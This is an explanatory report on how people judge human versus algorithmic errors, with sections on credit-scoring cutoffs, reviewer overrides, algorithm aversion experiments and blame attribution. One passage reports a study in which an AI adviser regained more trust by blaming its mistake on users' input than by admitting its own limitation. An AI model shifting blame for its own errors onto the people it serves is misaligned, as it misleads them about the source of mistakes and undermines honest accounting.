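# How people judge human and machine errors, and whether human review can soften algorithmic cutoffs

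## Scores, cutoffs, overrides and how error judgements are measured

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a fixed procedure, usually a statistical model of past cases, to help decide what happens to a person, such as whether a bank lends to her, a court jails her before trial, or a hospital admits her. Both these procedures and the officials who work alongside them make mistakes. Psychologists have asked whether people judge the same mistake differently when a machine makes it. Many institutions let their staff depart from the algorithm in the hope that they will make the exceptions a rule cannot, and economists and lawyers have studied whether staff use the power that way. Both questions matter to anyone who has to approve an exception, since that person may have to answer for it later.

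### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. She states her income, her job and how long she has lived at her address, and the bank pulls her credit report. A scoring model turns this information into a score, a number that estimates her risk or likely success as a borrower.

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains how banks build such a model. It is a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, and its text dates from March 2007. The modeller takes a sample of old cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. She looks for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones and assigns points to each possible answer, which add up to an applicant's score. She has to guess how the rejected applicants would have done, because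 they never had a loan to repay or default on.

A raw score mostly ranks people. To turn it into a probability, a bank has to compare scores with its own borrowers' repayment records. If the reference chart shows one bad account in 20 at a certain score but the bank is seeing five in 20, the bank needs to adjust the chart. Scales also differ in direction, so a high credit score usually means a safe borrower, while a high score in a bail system can mean a dangerous defendant.

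Next the bank picks a cutoff, the score at which the recommended or automatic decision changes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the bank earns $500 on a customer who repays and loses $4,500 on one who defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected gain from lending is 500(1 − p) − 4,500p, which is positive only when p is under 10 percent. The bank therefore sets the cutoff at the score where one borrower in ten defaults. A bank that earned more per customer, or wanted to grow, would set it elsewhere, so the cutoff reflects the bank's appetite for risk as well as its data.

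Our applicant scores 197 and the cutoff is 200, so the software recommends refusal, though she differs little from someone who scores 201. Some banks plan for such cases with what the FDIC calls cut-off bands. The general term is a review band, meaning a range of scores around the cutoff in which cases go to a reviewer, the person with authority to confirm or change the algorithm's decision. The reviewer in a bank is usually an underwriter. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) defines underwriting as the process by which a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get a loan.

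The reviewer calls the applicant's employer and learns that she starts a better-paid job next month. This is private information, a fact about the case that the reviewer has and the algorithm does not. He approves the card. His decision is an override because it departs from the algorithm's recommendation, and a lenient override because it treats her better. If she had scored 204 and he had turned her down because her story didn't make sense, that would have been a harsh override.

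Lenders have their own names for these overrides, which are easy to get backwards. *Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, defines a high-side override as an account that scores above the cutoff but that staff decline anyway. A low-side override is the lenient kind, where staff approve an account that scores below the cutoff. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, describes the same two types as rejecting an approved risk and accepting a rejected one.

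Softening a cutoff means using any practice that lets an institution make exceptions for some cases on the wrong side of it. Examples include lenient overrides and rounding up borderline exam marks.

### Errors the bank can see and errors it cannot

Risk scoring conventionally calls a predicted bad outcome "positive", as medical testing does. In lending, a false positive is someone the algorithm flags as a likely defaulter but who would have repaid. A false negative is someone it passes who later defaults. Human reviewers make both kinds of error too.

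| | She would have repaid | She would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | Correct, and the bank finds out | False negative, and the bank finds out |
| Bank refuses | False positive, and nobody finds out | Correct, and nobody finds out |

The bottom row is a problem because some mistakes never come to light. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) observes that lenders and bail judges discover their mistakes only when they choose the lenient action and something bad follows. A refused applicant has no chance to show that the refusal was wrong. McKay suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness. Where staff make many harsh overrides, FICO advises lenders to approve a small portion of those applicants and track how they perform, which supplies some of the missing evidence.

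The two errors are also not equally serious, so a simple count of mistakes cannot show whether a person or an algorithm decides better. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which examined a risk assessment that US judges see before ruling on pretrial release, assigned separate weights to a bad outcome and an unnecessarily harsh decision. The researchers then worked out for which pairs of weights the judge's decisions beat the algorithm's recommendations, but someone still has to choose the weights, because statistics can't determine them.

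### Predictions, recommendations and degrees of automation

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, for example that 12 percent of applicants like this one will default. A recommendation is a suggested action, such as refusing the application. Most systems present both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one influences the reviewer's decision.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a case in which the recommendations to judges changed while the scoring stayed the same. From March 2011 Kentucky scored defendants on 12 questions, for a total of 0 to 24 points, and told judges only whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011 the legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges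 now received a recommendation of leniency for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14.

Judges released more defendants with scores just below the cutoff without money bail, but did not change their decisions just above it. McKay puts the rise in lenient decisions at 50 percent for scores just below the cutoff, while Albright's abstract gives 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. Both figures are large, and better prediction can't explain the effect because the predictions had not changed. Albright's interpretation is that the recommendation changed the repercussions a judge could face for a lenient decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) builds a general theory on the same idea. If departing from a recommendation can trigger an audit or a backlash, the reviewer has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right.

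How much this matters depends on how far the institution has automated the decision. McKay reproduces Albright's four-step scale: no algorithmic information, predictions, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. A useful question about exceptions is what happens when the staff do nothing.

If the score is only advice, nothing is decided until a person reviews the file, and the score is one item in it. If the algorithm sets a default that staff can override, its decision takes effect unless a reviewer steps in, and the reviewer often has to write down a reason. If the decision is fully automatic with a right of appeal, no member of staff looks at the case until the applicant complains, so she has to know that she can appeal and think it worth the effort. Real systems mix these arrangements. A bank with a review band may decide automatically for everyone far from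 the cutoff and treat the score as advice for people near it.

### The human-or-machine vignette

To learn whether people judge human and machine errors differently, researchers need pairs of errors that differ only in who made them. Real accidents don't come in such pairs, so the standard experiment uses a vignette, a very short story in which the culprit can be either a person or a machine. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, César Hidalgo describes dozens of these experiments, which his team ran with thousands of Americans. In one story, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a tsunami alert system fails to alert a coastal town.

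In the excavator scenario, each participant is randomly assigned one of two versions. One says a human driver was digging, the other says the excavator was autonomous, and the rest of the text is identical. Everyone then answers the same questions, on numbered scales, about how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, and whether they would hire this driver or machine for a similar job. If the two groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce, researchers attribute the difference to whether a human or a machine was digging.

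Hidalgo's team also used the ratings to fit a statistical model that predicts how wrong people find an action from how harmful and how intentional they think it is, and compared the results for human and machine actors. If people treat the two differently, they might judge machines more harshly by a constant amount in every story, which would be plain bias. Or they might weigh harm and intention differently depending on who acted, in which case the size of the gap, and perhaps its direction, would change from story to story.

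The vignette design is inexpensive and well controlled, but participants lose nothing by the mistake and have never seen the person or machine do anything else. The word used for the machine can also affect the results. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, participants rated their trust in a system after seeing it err on a task involving stocks or cryptocurrency. Trust averaged 67.07 when the system was called AI and 62.65 when it was called an algorithm. A small gap between "human" and "machine" in a single vignette study therefore deserves some caution, since changing the machine's name can shift ratings by about four points.

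### Five measures of an error judgement

"Judging an error more harshly" can mean at least five things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Loss of trust is the most common measure of how people judge errors. Measuring it requires a comparison, because trust that is low after an error may have been low before it. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* collects ratings each round and adjusts the rating given after the error for the rating from the previous round. Another method is to compare people who saw an error with people who saw none. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) does this for a human adviser whose work an AI may check. It uses a trustworthiness questionnaire, a 100-point trust scale, and further questions about the adviser, the AI and the two as a team.

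People can blame several parties for the same error. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) had participants rate how much they blamed the AI system, its developer and its user, each on a separate seven-point scale. Participants who stressed the machine's own part in the decision tended to blame the developer more, so blame is not a fixed total divided among the parties. A study that measures only blame of the machine therefore misses much of what people think.

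Forgiveness is the least developed of the five. *Forgiveness in human machine interaction* (2025) used focus groups to study what it means to forgive a technology for an error, and is intended as a starting point for a new area of research. The concept is tricky because a person who never blamed the machine has nothing to forgive it for. Writers also use the word loosely. The headline on Hidalgo's article includes "forgive", but his team modelled moral wrongness.

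Researchers can study punishment by asking people for their views on it or by letting them punish someone. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports participants' views on punishing automated agents for legal offences. In the laboratory experiment of *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants first solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to let their own result count or to rely on an agent, which was another player in one condition and an algorithm in the other. The choice affected a third person's pay. Participants could then punish or reward one another, with money at stake. The experiment tests whether people are punished less for delegating to an algorithm than for delegating to another player.

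The last measure is the participant's choice of who decides next time. Researchers can ask about this in a questionnaire, as *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* does with a seven-point scale of willingness to use the adviser again. Behaviour is better evidence, and researchers can observe whom the participant actually picks or how far she departs from the advice she gets.

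People's stated trust in an adviser can differ from how closely they follow its advice. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a loan-decision experiment in which participants worked with a human adviser, an AI or a conventional decision-support system. They reported more trust in the human (84.73) than in the AI (76.35) or the support system (78.31), but the type of adviser had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the recommendations. After participants saw the adviser fail, their decisions were about one and a half times as far from the recommended figure, while their stated trust fell by less than four points, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

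Those are group averages, but the same split appears within individuals. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems invented facts, reasoned shallowly and were weak at mathematics, but still relied on them readily because they were available at any hour and nobody would judge a silly question. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* wanted to punish machines but doubted that punishment would deter anything or deliver retribution. Opposite findings on whether people are harder on machines can therefore both be right if one study measured trust and the other measured blame.

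### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Two terms for people's attitudes to algorithms recur in this research. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The name comes from experiments in which people watched a forecasting model make mistakes and then chose a human forecaster over it. Algorithm appreciation is giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

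A person could show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, because aversion is about choosing between deciders and appreciation is about weighing advice. They might rely heavily on the software's estimate but still firmly want a human to make the final call. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Unlike appreciation, it is always a mistake. Relying on an algorithm with a good record is often sensible, but a reviewer with automation bias confirms the refusal even though the employer's letter in the file shows that it is wrong.

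## The view that machine errors are forgiven less than human ones

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the five experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. Dietvorst and his colleagues argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. He may be reluctant to use his GPS again if it suggested the detour, but he dismisses the mistake if the detour was his own idea.

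Formulas usually forecast better than people do, so someone who drops a formula after one bad forecast will often end up with worse forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 percent on average.

### Betting on a model or on a person

In three of the experiments, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read real information about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, respect from fellow students and later career success. In the other two, they guessed a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of information.

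The first admissions experiment randomly assigned 361 people to four groups:

- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true answer.
- The human group made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the true answer after each.
- The model-and-human group made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well.
- The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The airline experiments used ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

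Human forecasters made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model in the admissions task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 610 (83 percent) saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it. People who had seen the model's forecasts usually bet on the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

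In one version of the study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it. Pride in their own forecasts therefore can't fully explain their reluctance. It probably contributes, though, because participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

The size of the effect varied a good deal. The published test results convert to a correlation between seeing the model perform and betting on the human of about 0.38 in the first admissions experiment, 0.23 in the version with a stranger, and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's lead was much bigger. These figures compare people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had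 seen the model win. It was significant in the repeat with 1,036 people, which the team ran because similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

In the first experiment, the control group guessed that the model would land within five percentiles of the actual result 47 percent of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18 percent. People who had watched the model guessed 28 percent, which was closer to the true figure, so some loss of confidence was justified. But those who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's still guessed, on average, that the model would hit the target more often than they would (37 against 32 percent). Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. Beliefs about accuracy therefore explain only part of the choice.

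### A wrongly refused applicant

Those experiments measured reliance, while *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) measured a wider set of reactions, using a vignette close to this report's subject. John, who is struggling financially, applies for a job or a mortgage and is rejected even though he meets the requirements. Participants learned that the mistake was entirely the fault of either a human (a recruiter or loan underwriter) or an algorithm. In the mild version, John has to cut back on food and leisure for a couple of months, and in the severe version he loses his home.

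The main analysis covered 709 people from Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered on five-point scales. The last column gives eta squared, the share of the total variation in answers explained by whether a human or an algorithm made the mistake.

| Reaction | Human erred | Algorithm erred | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the error | 2.81 | 2.59 | 0.02 |
| Negative emotion | 3.04 | 3.21 | 0.01 |
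| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 | 0.06 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 | 0.02 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 | 0.11 |
| Train the person or improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 | 0.09 |
| Fire the person or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 | 0.12 |

People accepted the algorithm's error less than the human's, felt worse about it and forgave it less, as this view predicts. But the differences were small. Whether a human or the algorithm made the error accounted for 2 percent of the variation in forgiveness and 1 percent in emotion, and the difference in emotion became marginal once the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to technology and how much they used it.

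Participants also blamed algorithms less than humans and held them less accountable, and these differences were larger than the difference in forgiveness. This makes the forgiveness result hard to interpret. Participants rated statements such as "The decision maker should be forgiven for the mistake." Someone might disagree because she is angry with the algorithm, or because she thinks forgiving software makes no sense. The lower blame fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, and Renier and colleagues conclude that people react to algorithms as something non-human.

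The largest difference was that people were more inclined to get rid of an algorithm that had made a mistake than a person who had. This comparison isn't quite even either, because only the underwriter would lose a livelihood. Still, the result matters most in practice, because an institution whose algorithm makes one well-publicised mistake should expect calls to drop it. Renier and colleagues found that these calls were about as strong when John lost some comforts as when he lost his house. People were about equally willing to keep dealing with the company whether a human or an algorithm had made the mistake.

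### Three explanations

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more. Renier and colleagues draw this explanation from work on automation by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) and by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). People make allowances for human mistakes because they expect them, but they see a machine's mistake as a failure at the only thing it was meant to do.

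People do have high expectations of machines. Before seeing any airline forecasts, participants in the larger experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would manage 17. In fact, the model got six right and the participants got two. People who had watched the model cut their estimate for it to 15, and people who had seen only their own mistakes cut their estimate for themselves to eight. Both estimates fell by about half, but the drop was larger for the model, at 15 states compared with nine.

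Other evidence fits less well. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) had participants forecast operating-room schedules over 14 rounds with advice from a computer or a human specialist, and gave them bad advice about halfway through. According to Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice*, use of the computer's advice then fell from 70 percent to under 45 percent, while use of the human's fell by only about 5 percent. Participants had reported equal trust in the two at the start, so higher initial trust in the computer does not explain the larger drop.

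Renier and colleagues tested more directly whether high expectations cause the harsh reaction. They told some participants that such algorithms make as many mistakes as human recruiters or underwriters, and told others that the algorithms make fewer. If high expectations were the cause, the first group should have reacted less harshly, but the researchers found no detectable difference between the groups. They suggest that people may take a single error as a sign that the algorithm is broken, in which case its average record hardly matters. This is a guess, since they did not measure what participants expected of a machine.

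People also seem to trust today's chatbots a great deal before seeing how well they perform. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an adviser and then learn the right answer. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted large language models 83 percent of the time and other people 65 percent. Across the experiments, reliance on the models tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

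Jones and colleagues also varied whether the adviser was right on all of the first four questions or only half of them. The perfect record helped the language models more than the human advisers, so errors hurt the models more, as this view predicts. But people still followed the models more overall. A machine can lose more trust than a person for the same error and still be trusted more afterwards, so studies that measure only the loss of trust will seem to contradict studies that measure only how much trust remains.

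Another explanation is that people are reluctant to accept a formula that is certain to be somewhat wrong when they think a human might be exactly right. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) attributes this idea to Einhorn (1986). Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) made it more precise, arguing that each additional point of error bothers people less than the one before, so the difference between perfect and slightly wrong feels larger than the difference between wrong and very wrong.

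This can lead someone to choose the worse forecaster. Suppose someone's disappointment with a forecast equals the square root of its error. A model that is always off by 4 causes a disappointment of 2 every time. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average disappointment of only 1.5. Anyone who feels errors this way will prefer the human forecaster and feel that the choice is sensible.

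The 2015 experiments count against the simple version of this idea. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to produce a perfect forecast. Even among airline participants who thought so, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. The version with diminishing disappointment fits the results somewhat better, because it implies more aversion where outcomes are harder to forecast, and the effect was larger for students' careers than for airline traffic. This support is weak, however, because the two tasks also had different participants, mostly young adults in a laboratory for one and older people online for the other.

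The third explanation is that people think machines can't learn. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale where 3 meant equal and 5 meant the human was much better. The average for learning from mistakes was between 3.7 and 3.9 in every experiment that included the question. It makes sense to drop a machine after a mistake if you expect only a person to improve. But this was a poor reason during the paid admissions forecasts, because nobody received any feedback and so nobody could improve. People may have applied a habit from ordinary life.

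Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) drew on this explanation to propose that the errors that put people off an algorithm can increase trust in it once people see them as chances for the algorithm to learn.

### After a correction or an apology

If that is right, an algorithm that visibly corrects itself should escape much of the penalty. In the first study of *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, a 2020 academic poster, Sun and Cryder found that a corrected error made people less likely to choose a human but not less likely to choose an algorithm. The 302 participants read a scenario and chose between the two for the next task. When neither had erred, 28 percent chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had erred and corrected itself, 33 percent chose it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the human had erred and made a correction, 56 percent chose the algorithm.

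A second study found a consistent pattern among 761 people in six kinds of task. Neither study included an error that stayed uncorrected, so they can't separate the effect of the correction from that of the error. A third study separated the two effects, using 476 people who predicted strangers' incomes for a bonus. Participants who saw both the algorithm and themselves make errors turned against the algorithm, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. When both could learn from their errors, trust in the algorithm recovered.

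A poster is weak evidence, and two of its three studies use hypothetical scenarios. But the third reproduces the original aversion and then removes it, so the result is hard to dismiss as a failure to find the effect. It suggests that people are slow to forgive a machine they think can't change, and that the aversion weakens once they see it improve.

Apologies don't demonstrate improvement, and they seem to help machines less. In two experiments in *Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), participants received advice from an AI or a human expert. The advice was accurate at first and then plainly wrong, and an apology followed in most versions. The researchers measured reliance by the weight people put on the advice, which is the fraction of the distance they moved from their own first estimate to the adviser's. Someone who guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 70 has given the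 advice a weight of 0.5.

After an error and an apology, that weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper. Stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference. OwnYourAI sells AI services, so its summary is weaker evidence than the paper itself would be, but other work on trust after errors also finds a gap between what people do and what they say.

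A plain apology did not significantly repair trust in the AI. At least when the task was estimating weight rather than judging attractiveness, participants relied on the AI more after it blamed its error on the information people had given it than after it admitted its own limitations. One possible reason is that people assume an AI's abilities are fixed, so they expect an admitted flaw to persist but don't doubt the AI's competence when the error came from bad input.

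Most of the earlier research reviewed in *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) favoured having the machine accept the blame. Findings may differ partly because some machines seem more human than others. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming something else.

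Robots' apologies have also had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it did harm. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which neither apologies, denials, explanations nor promises fully restored trust after a robot had made three mistakes. The experiment didn't include a human co-worker who made the same mistakes, so it can't show that people would have forgiven a person more readily.

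Explanations seem to work better than apologies at keeping people using a system. TU Dortmund reports a 2026 experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed and then tried to repair the damage. Human-like responses and explanations of how the system worked restored stated trust about equally, but more people kept using the system after an explanation.

### When distrust spreads to other algorithms

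An error can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied failures in public services and found that an algorithm's failure lowered trust in other algorithms more than an official's failure lowered trust in other officials. They attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. On this account, a program that miscalculated a benefit payment would make people doubt other programs more than an officer's same mistake would make them doubt other officers.

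This strengthens the view considerably, because one machine's error can also reduce trust in other machines. If a government office introduces a faulty scoring system, the public may also distrust a sound one in another office.

In the airline forecasts, people who saw only the model's mistakes also became less optimistic about human forecasters. They cut the number of states they expected a person to rank exactly right from 17 to nine, almost as low as the estimate from people who had made the forecasts and seen their own mistakes. When humans and a machine attempt the same task, people can learn from the machine's errors that the task is hard, and lose some confidence in the humans too.

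## The view that people are blamed more than machines for the same error

Participants who read about John, the wrongly refused applicant, forgave the algorithm slightly less than the human, but they also blamed it less, and by a larger margin. Several research groups consider the lower blame typical. They think people reserve blame for those who could have known better, and rarely see software that way.

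### Blame and the perception of a mind

People decide how much to blame someone for harm by asking whether she intended it, saw it coming and could have acted differently. These are all questions about her mind. Psychologists call guesses about what goes on in someone else's head "mind perception," and people make them about animals and machines too.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) divided what people look for in a mind into two capacities. Agency is the capacity to intend and act, which includes planning, remembering and telling right from wrong. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain. On this theory, someone needs agency to do wrong and experience to be wronged, so a newborn can be a victim but not a culprit. The law similarly holds people with diminished mental capacity less responsible for what they do.

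Few people would think a scoring model that turns down thousands of applicants meant to hurt any of them. If blame depends on agency, software should get less blame than an underwriter for the same wrongful refusal.

### When a company's algorithm does the harm

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, applied this idea to companies. In eight experiments, they told participants that either an algorithm or a person had made a harmful mistake, then measured how they treated the company. Participants usually treated the company better when the algorithm was at fault.

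In one experiment, 177 students typed out a newspaper article, and a lab administrator then told them that a glitch had lost their work. Of those told that an algorithm had caused the glitch, 64 percent agreed to retype the article, compared with 42 percent of those told that a person had caused it. In another experiment, an electronics retailer ran a charity appeal that called the coronavirus the "Chinese virus", then apologised. Participants could give some of their $1.50 fee to the charity through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if algorithms had designed the appeal and eight cents if managers had.

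To test whether people just prefer companies that use algorithms, Srinivasan and Abi also asked 403 people to rate an investment company that either had or hadn't lost its clients' money. Without a loss, ratings didn't differ significantly between companies that relied on algorithms and those that relied on staff. After a loss, participants rated the company 4.55 if an algorithm had caused it and 3.63 if a manager had.

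To test the explanation, Srinivasan and Abi told 251 people that a mistake by either an algorithm or employees at Fiat Chrysler had caused a dangerous cruise-control defect. Participants saw less agency in the algorithm than in the employees (3.65 against 4.87) and held it less responsible (4.53 against 5.11). They also thought better of the brand when the algorithm was at fault (4.59 against 4.17). The researchers had predicted that people would hold the algorithm less responsible because they saw less agency in it, and would therefore think better of the brand. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps, this path was statistically significant but accounted for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point gap in brand ratings.

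The published coefficients also show that, among participants who read about the same culprit and held it equally responsible, those who saw more agency in it liked the brand more. This effect favours the employees by about 0.38 points, so perceived agency on balance helped them rather than the algorithm. Most of the brand's advantage after an algorithm's error must have come from something the experiment didn't measure. Srinivasan and Abi acknowledge that their explanation is partial.

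Their better evidence comes from experiments that varied how human the algorithm or its task seemed. The table shows average opinions of the company, where higher numbers are more favorable.

| What went wrong | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, ordinary algorithm | 3.63 | 4.25 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called Charles | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.20 | 4.76 |
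| Offensive tweets, algorithm that learns from past data | 4.20 | 4.21 |
| Unsuitable clothes, stylist chose alone | 3.37 | 3.82 |
| Unsuitable clothes, stylist worked with the customer | 3.48 | 3.41 |
| University misjudged applicants' test scores | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| University misjudged applicants' personalities | 4.28 | 3.76 |

Most of the company's advantage disappeared when the algorithm was called Charles or was said to have learned from past data. The second result limits where the main finding applies, because today's AI systems learn from data and banks fit their scoring models to old cases. A company whose customers know this may get no benefit from blaming the software.

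The university example is closest to the decisions institutions make with scores and cutoffs. Participants read that an error had led a university to reject hundreds of qualified Asian-American applicants. They judged the university less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a person's when the error concerned test scores, but more harshly when it concerned traits such as kindness and courage.

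Srinivasan and Abi suggest that people see more of a mind in an algorithm that judges personality. This could explain why the algorithm lost its advantage, but not why it ended up worse off than the human, unless people think it has more of a mind than the admissions staff. A simpler explanation is that people doubt software can judge kindness and blame the university for using it to do so.

### Discrimination without a motive

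Amazon once developed an applicant-screening algorithm that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the algorithm and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) based a vignette on the case. In the vignette, either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm rated résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women.

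Bigman and colleagues predicted that people would be less angry at a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women than at a recruiter who does, because people judge discrimination partly by its motive. An employer who picks a man may be prejudiced or may think him better qualified, so observers look for signs of prejudice, and they don't expect to find any in software. People might instead have been angrier at the algorithm, because it can reject far more women than any one recruiter and because people tend to judge unusual behaviour more harshly than common behaviour.

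Their eight experiments used online samples of Americans, a roughly representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. Over 3,900 people took part in total, according to a blog summary, *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. The researchers registered their plans in advance for every experiment except the Norwegian one. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and the researchers traced this to a belief that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. In Norway, even people who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

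Two other results support the account based on motives. Participants were angrier at a discriminatory algorithm when male programmers at a company known for sexism had written it, which let participants attribute prejudice to the people behind it. Companies also got less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm had done it than when employees had. If people simply favored algorithms, they should have given the companies that used one more credit.

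Participants were also less likely to hold the company responsible, or to find it legally liable, when its algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This is harder to defend than their leniency towards the software. An algorithm can't dislike women, but that doesn't show that the company took care, because a company can train an algorithm on biased records without checking them. Bigman and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that penalises women because they have tended to leave the firm sooner, when they may have left because the workplace was sexist. Some research on biased algorithms does not find that people judge them more leniently.

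### A human and a machine driving the same car

In those experiments, participants read about either a human or a machine. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, put a human and a machine in the same story. They had noticed a rumour that spread after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which neither the driver nor the car braked. The rumour was that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

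Awad and Levine's vignettes describe a car that kills a pedestrian. A main driver steers, and a second driver monitors and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. In some vignettes, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second driver errs. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both err. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100.

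When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver. Making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by about 64 points, while being human rather than a machine raised it by about two, which was not a reliable difference. When both erred, the human's blame rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's.

The machine's rating also depended on whether a human or another machine monitored it. A machine that drove received an average rating of 68 with a machine monitor and 57 with a human monitor, though it had done the same thing in both cases. In the second experiment, a fully automated car with no human driver was rated 75.6.

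People therefore don't always excuse machines. Machines received less blame when a human was also at fault, but not when they alone erred, so seeming mindless can't by itself explain the reduction. The size of the reduction also varied considerably across the three later experiments, where the human received 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points more blame than the machine. The 2.6-point difference came from by far the largest sample, 2,000 people.

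In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants also put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people blame whoever could have prevented the harm. It is also relevant to officials who review algorithmic decisions, since they may have little chance to catch a mistake. But studies of cars have mixed results, and Franklin and colleagues found the opposite.

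### Responsibility across many studies

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with a human partner or with a machine, such as a robot, chatbot or virtual character, that performed equally well. Participants held the machines about half a standard deviation less responsible for what happened. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a machine falls at roughly the 30th percentile of ratings for a human.

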